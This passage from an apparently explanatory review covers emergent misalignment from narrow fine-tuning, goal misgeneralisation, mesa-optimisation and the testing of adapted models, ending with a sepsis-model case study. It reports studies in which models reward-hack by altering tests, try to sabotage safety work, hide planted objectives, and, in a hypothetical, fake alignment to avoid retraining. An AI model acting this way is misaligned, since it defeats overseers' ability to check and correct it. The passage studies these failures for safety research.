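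A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the answers it is learning come from a malicious author. A malicious author puts flaws in 90% of programs and a careful one in 5%, so each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 90/5 = 18. After one, two and three flawed programs, the probability is 15%, 77% and 98%. If the user has asked for flaws, both authors supply them, so the probability stays at 1%. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it favours weights that predict the training answers well, and a model that treats the author as malicious predicts unrequested flaws better.

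The control has not worked as well in smaller models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and training on the security-course version led to 4.5% to 8.0%, so the order was, if anything, reversed. As expected, the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers more for insecure code than for the security-course version. But the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect, and a first step on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code did. The evidence that intent matters therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o.

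### The persona account

The most developed explanation is the Persona Selection Model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by all kinds of authors, including careful doctors and fraudsters, so it must be able to represent many characters. According to the Persona Selection Model, later training picks out and refines one of these characters, a helpful assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on bad answers makes a worse character more likely, and the model's behaviour changes on every subject because it uses the same character in every conversation.

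Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing the activity along these directions reliably increased misbehaviour across many tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether emergent misalignment depends on the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned the purely pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. The resulting model responded to every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while versions trained on secure code did not. The rate is uncertain because a line of malicious code can count both as the trained behaviour and as misalignment. Still,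 the effect evidently doesn't require assistant training.

A rival explanation does not involve characters. Training on the narrow task may change some weights that also happen to affect other behaviour, making the wider changes a by-product. Nadaf tested whether the connection between subjects exists before fine-tuning begins, in three steps.

1. Give the untouched model an answer to read twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that describes the same speaker as cautious.
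2. Subtract the internal activity in the second reading from that in the first. The words of the answer are identical, so the difference reflects who the model takes the speaker to be.
3. Repeat this for many answers in four subjects, and keep the four strongest directions for each subject. Together, such a set of directions forms a subspace.

The model's activity has 5,120 dimensions, so unrelated subspaces of this size should hardly overlap, but the four subjects' subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

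Nadaf then removed the common subspace from the model's activity while fine-tuning it on harmful advice, so that the model could not use those directions. Safety-preserving fine-tuning applies the same subtraction to slopes. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the activity of a model with no harmful training.

| Model | What Nadaf changed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | Nothing | 27.7% |
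| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | Removed the subspace throughout training | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | Removed a random subspace throughout training | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned on harmful advice | Added the subspace, at increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| Never fine-tuned on harmful advice | Added a random direction, at the same strengths | No misalignment |

This is good evidence for the persona account, because Nadaf defined the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, and both removing it and adding it had the predicted effect. Removing the subspace is less good as a remedy, because the model trained without it also failed to learn the harmful advice, scoring 0.000 on the trained behaviour compared with 0.902 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. The removal may therefore have taken away the model's ability to play any bad character, on any subject.

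The timing and method of the intervention also matter. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers. Blocking weight changes along the subspace, but not activity, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed a smaller model's activity away from the persona direction during training. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the training compensated for the push.

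All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, which had already been trained as an assistant. They show that the subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that pretraining created it.

The persona account also leaves open why training does not teach the model to be harmful on only one subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a possible answer from Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, and that the general solution is more stable. A model that is harmful only in programming has to learn both the harmful behaviour and when not to produce it.

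### How many models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with up to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code, and ran each experiment twice with different random seeds. The models then completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, including one about what they would do after a betrayal. A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. This comparison excludes the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

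Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both runs. The gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models tended to have larger gaps. Three more models met the standard in one run. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o, where misalignment on the same sentences rose by 13.4 percentage points.

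The figure of two in 12 applies to insecure code, which seems to be a weak trigger for open models. Betley and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which harmful medical, financial and sports advice led to misalignment rates of up to 40% in models with at most 32 billion weights. The model in Nadaf's main experiment, which reached 27.7%, has only 14 billion weights.

The relationship with size is also in doubt. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found no clear link. The most affected model had 14 billion weights. One with 27 billion hardly changed, but its unusual design may have limited what the LoRA fine-tuning could change. Their largest model has 70 billion weights, so they did not test the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. They also trained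 each model only once on each dataset.

### Whether stopping early prevents it

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Across the seven training runs in which misalignment appeared, these copies had learned 93% of the task on average. The figure was above 90% in five runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained that model with much smaller steps. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

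Betley and colleagues are more doubtful. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the secure-code and insecure-code models also began to differ on the task before they differed in misalignment. But both differences kept growing, so there was no point at which the insecure-code model had finished learning the task and was still unaffected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. They tried several schedules for changing the step size during training, and none produced a model that was clearly better aligned at the same or lower loss.

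These results conflict less than they seem to. Stopping early works if the developer has little need for the last part of the task, but it is a bigger sacrifice if the developer needs the lowest possible loss. The developer also has to know when to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein could compare each model with a matching one trained on secure code, but a company that doesn't know its data contain bad answers has no such model for comparison. Even when the comparison shows no significant gap, there may be a small one that 720 completions could not detect.

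### Whether a little good data reverses it

Some earlier studies suggested that a misaligned model recovers after brief training on good answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by alternately training Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice realigned it. The model then stayed aligned even when it was trained on the risky advice again.

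The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and returning to the risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and recovery are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Their evidence is stronger for recovery, since the initial misalignment did not depend on the longer safe answers. Developers therefore face the risk that a few good examples can make a model pass a test without fixing its misalignment.

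### What a single rate hides

Most studies report one misalignment rate, usually from the original eight questions. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. This is the share of the possible worsening that took place. A rise from 50% to 60% gives 0.2, and so does a rise from 0% to 20%.

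The eight questions were a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions, but discrimination worsened by 0.18. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers also produced a rate of zero, but deception worsened by 0.31.

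Some of these changes could reflect lost ability, because a model that knows less gives more false answers. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so its overall score of 0.565 may be too high. Lost ability is a less likely explanation for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 0.306 and lost only 1.7 points. When Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers to the same prompts, misbehaviour hardly increased, so the content of the answers must cause most of the effect.

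### What survives the criticism

Several independent groups have reproduced the basic finding with different models, datasets and tests. These groups include its critics, with Schreiber and Goldstein reproducing it in GPT-4o and Rao and colleagues in Qwen2.5-14B. Broader claims have not held up, such as that insecure code misaligns most capable models, or that one percentage can describe the result. No study has yet shown how to predict how much misalignment a given dataset will produce in a given model.

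A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records is more likely to have wrong or outdated advice in its data than insecure code. Bad medical advice is one of the stronger triggers, but the experiments used datasets made up of bad answers, so they don't show how much a few errors among thousands of good answers would matter.

Much of the training data was also written by language models, which could have introduced patterns into it. To rule this out, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Betley and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with incorrect human answers, misalignment was closely tied to incoherence, so it may have partly reflected general damage to the model.

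One of the subliminal learning experiments also used emergent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues created the misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code.

### The same effect from examples in a prompt

If fine-tuning only makes an existing character more likely, examples in a prompt should be able to do the same. Afonin and colleagues (2025), cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, tested this. Prompts containing examples of bad medical or security advice led to misaligned answers on other subjects in 2% to 17% of cases. Examples of insecure code had no effect, which is consistent with insecure code being a weak trigger of misalignment in open models.

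The rates are lower than the highest from fine-tuning. Even so, if a hospital gives a model its recent reports as examples and some contain reckless advice, those reports could influence more than the style of new ones. Removing the examples from the prompt should remove the effect, and is much easier than repairing a fine-tuned model.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

In the experiments above, someone supplied the bad answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so the model can discover bad behaviour by itself. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model might alter a program's tests so that they pass even though the program doesn't work.

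Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who first trained models on factual text about reward hacks and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that could be hacked. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as by trying to sabotage safety work. A developer could not have prevented this by screening example answers, because the models produced the cheating themselves and the reward reinforced it.

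Inoculation prompting is a countermeasure that uses the same logic as the security-course control. The developer instructs the model during training to do the unwanted thing, so that doing it is obedient and gives little evidence about the model's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues (2025) used it in fine-tuning to cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but that well-chosen prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. A low rate on standard questions may therefore mean only that the test did not include a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

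### Broad gains from training on good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to test whether narrow training in good behaviour can spread, as narrow training in bad behaviour can. They generated realistic conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which determined the reward.

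They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The first received only OpenAI's standard training data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model was significantly worse on three.

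In a stricter test, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the evaluations covered other subjects. This model beat the standard one on 17 of the 19 evaluations. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
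| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference was not statistically significant. The transfer also worked in the other direction. A model trained without any conversations on health or science still improved on health evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gains. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. The gains must come from what they rewarded, not from the conversations alone. The trained model also refused more often than the standard model, in 23.9% of the alignment tests against 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats against 1.5%. But when they compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of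 20 evaluations. It could also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognise as tests, it still did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

Training a model on good behaviour may also protect it against emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. The score for general misalignment fell by only 0.08 in the model trained on good traits, compared with 0.36 in the other model. The protection may not come from the traits, because 95% of the first model's reinforcement learning was standard and the other model had none at all. Tice and colleagues had found no such protection from good examples in pretraining.

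These tests covered subjects that were new to the models, but they often measured traits that training had already rewarded. Training that rewards truthfulness in medical conversations might be expected to reduce deception in programming, and Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of the evaluations may depend on the same underlying honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits govern behaviour across many situations. The results would be weaker evidence about good behaviour unrelated to any of the 15 traits.

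OpenAI also designed the training, ran it on its own models and tested the results, partly with internal evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat. Several independent groups have tested and confirmed the harmful effect. The beneficial effect still needs another team to test it by training a different developer's model, with traits and evaluations that OpenAI did not choose.

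## When skills carry over to a new setting but aims do not

A model can learn the wrong aim even when its training contains no bad answers and every reward is correct. Suppose a hospital rewards a scheduling model for giving urgent patients early appointments, and the urgent patients in its training records always had the longest referral letters. At a new hospital, the model might misread the booking system and double-book patients, which staff would notice within a day. It might instead use the system correctly but give the early appointments to patients with long letters, whether or not they are urgent.

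The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as earning little reward in a new setting while still acting capably and appearing to pursue a different goal. They call the first kind a failure of capability generalisation, and argue that it risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Goal misgeneralisation is also harder to notice, because the model appears to act purposefully and has passed every test that resembled its training.

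Making a model more capable may not correct its aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts reward. If the reward part is biased, improving the part that predicts effects makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong aim.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end.

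The training data could not have taught them otherwise. Let c be the coin's position and e the end of the level, and compare two rewards:

- "Reach the coin" pays 10 if the agent's path touches c.
- "Reach the end" pays 10 if the path touches e.

On every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so any path earns the same reward whether the developer meant to reward reaching the coin or reaching the end. Training would therefore be identical under either reward, and more levels of this kind would not separate them. What the agent learns then depends on which aim is easier for the network to acquire, and running right may be easier because it doesn't require recognising a coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when training cannot distinguish two goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other settings.

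Moving the coin in some training levels means that reaching the end and getting the coin no longer earn the same reward. If a share p of levels has a moved coin, an agent that always reaches the end but misses every moved coin averages 10(1 − p), while one that always gets the coin averages 10. At p = 2%, the difference is only 0.2 points. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% nevertheless made the agents much better at pursuing the moved coin, and that a larger share helped more.

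Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when they made the moved coin invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

### Other examples

Shah and colleagues also extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a model's goal has misgeneralised if the model could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits a different task. The first two examples in the table come from Langosco and colleagues, and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

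| Intended task | What training had in common | Behaviour after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese in a maze | The cheese was in the top right corner | The agent went to the corner, wherever the cheese was |
| Open chests, using one key for each | There were twice as many chests as keys | With twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Games lasted 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
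| Work out a sum, asking for any unknown values | All ten examples in the prompt had two unknowns | The language model Gopher asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2 |

In the third example, the agent itself caused the distribution shift by destroying the monsters. In the fourth, Gopher learned the unwanted behaviour from the prompt.

Shah and colleagues found another example in an agent that a different team had built. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every game, and a partner that knew the order often accompanied it in training. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe its own negative rewards throughout, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

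### Tests on newer language models

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that would fail in a known way. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are the same under both labels.

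If the model plays Alice with probability w, and each character is right 60% of the time when it answers, accuracy is 0.6w under label A and 0.6(1 − w) under label B. Reinforcement learning on label A alone can raise the reward by pushing w from 0.5 to 1, which raises accuracy under label A from 0.30 to 0.60 and cuts it to zero under label B. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the two characters, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but doesn't measure how often they arise naturally.

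*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) used a setup closer to CoinRun. It rewarded a language model for correctly answering questions where the right option was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

Language-model agents can also depart from a goal during use, without further training. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. All the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt under adversarial pressure. The study links this partly to the agents' growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the prompt, so the drift is weaker evidence that they learned a wrong goal in training.

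### Models that search for ways to reach an objective

An agent that runs to the right may be following a simple rule. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the more worrying possibility that training produces a model that itself searches through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

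Their argument has three steps.

1. Training selects models by their results, not by how they reach them.
2. In varied settings, a model that searches for a good action in each new case can do better than one with fixed rules.
3. Training constrains the objective of that search only where it affects results in training. If every door in training is red, a model that seeks red things does as well as one that seeks doors.

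A simple formula supports the second step. Measure search in bits, where one bit halves the set of options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different strategy. Building a model that does x bits of its own search in each situation costs f(x), and the rest of the budget is divided among the situations. The total search behind each action is then

(P − f(x))/N + x.

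Suppose, for illustration, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best value of x is 5, and the model's own search supplies less than 1% of the total. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and the search supplies 40%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions. The toy model also doesn't show that gradient descent, with its small steps, would find a model that searches.

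Meta-learning is the clearest case because the task requires an inner learning procedure, and in RL² the outer loop rewards results without specifying that procedure. Hubinger and colleagues considered RL² and similar work the closest existing research to mesa-optimisation.

The agent with the coloured spheres shows how an outer loop can produce an inner procedure that learns quickly but from the wrong source. The agent learned a new order in every game, and the outer loop rewarded it only for visiting the spheres in that order. Learning from rewards and copying the partner both worked in training, and the agent mainly copied.

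### What experiments have and have not demonstrated

RL² agents and the transformers trained on linear regression are good evidence that networks can implement learning procedures. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. The proof assumes that the agent is given these goals and does not imply that it has any of its own.

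A procedure that fits a line to the examples in a prompt has no aim beyond that prompt. The long-term safety concern is that a model might keep an unintended aim across many situations and plan to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme version, deceptive alignment, in which such a model understands that training would change it if it performed badly. To avoid being changed, it behaves well until it believes the threat has passed, so good behaviour in training would be no evidence of a good aim.

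None of the experiments described here shows such a model arising by itself. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that current systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a model with a hidden objective that simple tests of its answers failed to uncover, but its developers had planted the objective deliberately, so the result shows only that such an aim would be hard to find.

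### Are the goals only a description of behaviour?

Some critics object that "goal" describes what an observer sees rather than anything inside the model. One commenter in the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* finds the word awkward for a language model, whose failure may be only faulty pattern-matching. The definition of goal misgeneralisation used by Shah and colleagues is open to this objection because it requires no internal goal. They count the pneumonia classifiers of Zech and colleagues as an example, since these could be said to have the goal of detecting the hospital.

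Describing an agent in terms of goals is still useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents trained to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes. They placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones, and gave every object a score. The larger the difference between two scores, the more often the agent should choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Agents fine-tuned on a second goal still valued features of the first.

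There may be no single goal inside the network. The CoinRun agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it ran through, even though the reward estimates were highest just before the wall. Such behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the network stores an objective, but it can still be consistent enough to predict.

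Some attempts to find misgeneralised goals did not find such consistent behaviour. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the Shah paper's researchers describes testing whether a language model that summarised news would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

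### Does pretraining supply the intended concept?

The CoinRun agents learned only from the game, whereas a language model's training data includes text about coins and why people collect them. Broad pretraining might therefore make the intended aim the easiest one to learn. Tice and colleagues' results give this some support, since good examples in pretraining still improved the models' choices after later training.

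However, a model that knows a concept may not act on it. The model rewarded for always choosing option A had also been pretrained on text. Pretraining can even supply a competing aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent solved every puzzle that required a key to open a door, but a key that served no purpose still influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the agent associated keys with progress in games, though it did not test this directly.

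### Would more varied training data solve the problem?

Varied training data worked in CoinRun, and the agent that hoarded shields behaved correctly when it trained on games of 100 steps instead of 25. But the variation has to distinguish the intended aim from other aims that fit the training data. The original 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Transformers learning regression from prompts likewise generalised beyond their training tasks only once those tasks covered most of the task space.

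Some methods look for the missing variation automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its largest regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the best possible reward. This puts more weight on rare levels where pursuing the wrong aim loses the most reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to reach the moved coin by continuing to train on the new levels without reward information. The first method works only if such levels can appear in training, and the second needs access to the new setting.

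A developer cannot collect data from the future. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behaviour depended on the year in the question. Training on questions from 2025 improved its answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. They had again deliberately built the failure into the model, but real data also have features that stay constant until after release. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that keeps booking restaurants when its user would rather meet by video.

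However, according to Hubinger and colleagues' formula, more varied tasks favour models that do their own search, so the data that rule out a simple wrong aim could also make a mesa-optimiser more likely. No experiment described here tests that trade-off. The hospital's immediate remedy for the scheduling model is to add urgent patients with short letters and routine patients with long ones, provided someone has noticed that letter length and urgency went together.

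## Testing an adapted model and deciding who answers for it

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights, so earlier safety test results may no longer apply. They still help the developer decide what to look for. Biases from pretraining often survive fine-tuning, so a bias found in the original model may well remain in the adapted one. Good results carry over less reliably, since fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded chat model on patient questions should rerun the tests the original passed, and treat any it failed as warnings of problems the adapted model may share.

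### What to measure again

| Property | Why the earlier result may not hold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target task | Inputs and labels differ in the new setting | Use labelled cases from that setting which played no part in training |
| Errors in each subgroup | A good average can hide a group with many errors | Split the same cases by age, sex, disease or machine |
| Refusals | Fine-tuning can weaken them, even with methods meant to preserve them | Send harmful requests from more than one benchmark |
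| Behaviour on unrelated subjects | Narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects | Ask open questions outside the subject, including some in the format of the training data |
| Confidence | The same score can correspond to a different probability | Compare predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs |

The last row matters when staff act on a fixed threshold. About 70% of the films that a model rates as 70% likely to show pneumonia should actually show it. A model that ranks patients well can still fail this test after it is moved to a hospital where the disease is rarer.

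The developer also needs to run the same tests on the original model, because safety scores depend heavily on the set-up. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning procedure. The choice of benchmark can even reverse the conclusion, so a developer who runs only one could honestly report either an improvement or a decline. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion weights, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, gave harmful answers much less often than the original on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

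### How many tests it takes

If a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. No failures in n tests therefore put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 tests. A perfect result on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used would show only that the rate is below 0.9%. At that rate, a model that receives 1,000 such requests a day would comply with nine of them.

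Several common problems raise the number:

- A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. Getting back to 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests with no second failure.
- If an automated judge notices only 80% of failures, the developer needs 3,750 tests with none reported.
- Rewording 30 questions 100 times each does not give 3,000 independent tests. If the model treats all versions of a question alike, there are really only 30, and the limit is about 10%.
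- A limit for each of ten patient groups takes 3,000 tests per group.

Testing many versions of a model also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. A model that fails once in 1,000 times has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so the chosen version needs a fresh set of tests.

The calculation covers only cases like those in the test, so no number of ordinary CoinRun levels would have exposed the agents' wrong aim. The tests should resemble real use, including its rare and awkward cases. The developer also has to repeat them for each adapted version. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Running 3,000 tests on each would take about 8 million tests in total.

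### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

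Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model scored 0.63 on the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia, where 0.5 is guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

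Part of the gap came from a different definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms, but considered its definition imprecise and clinically unhelpful. The Michigan result alone therefore can't show how much of the drop came from a difference in patients.

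Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence of distribution shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from 0.54 to 0.72 from a single study of nine hospitals, and gives a pooled estimate of 0.65 over 11 sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in sicker patients.

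This first version was a logistic regression, a conventional model that gives each input a single weight, so large pretrained models are not the only ones that fail under distribution shift. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. That would make hospitals responsible for testing, but many adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

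Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. The last two columns show the alert threshold that catches 60% of cases, and the share of flagged encounters in which the patient had sepsis.

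| Health system | Ranking score | Threshold | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

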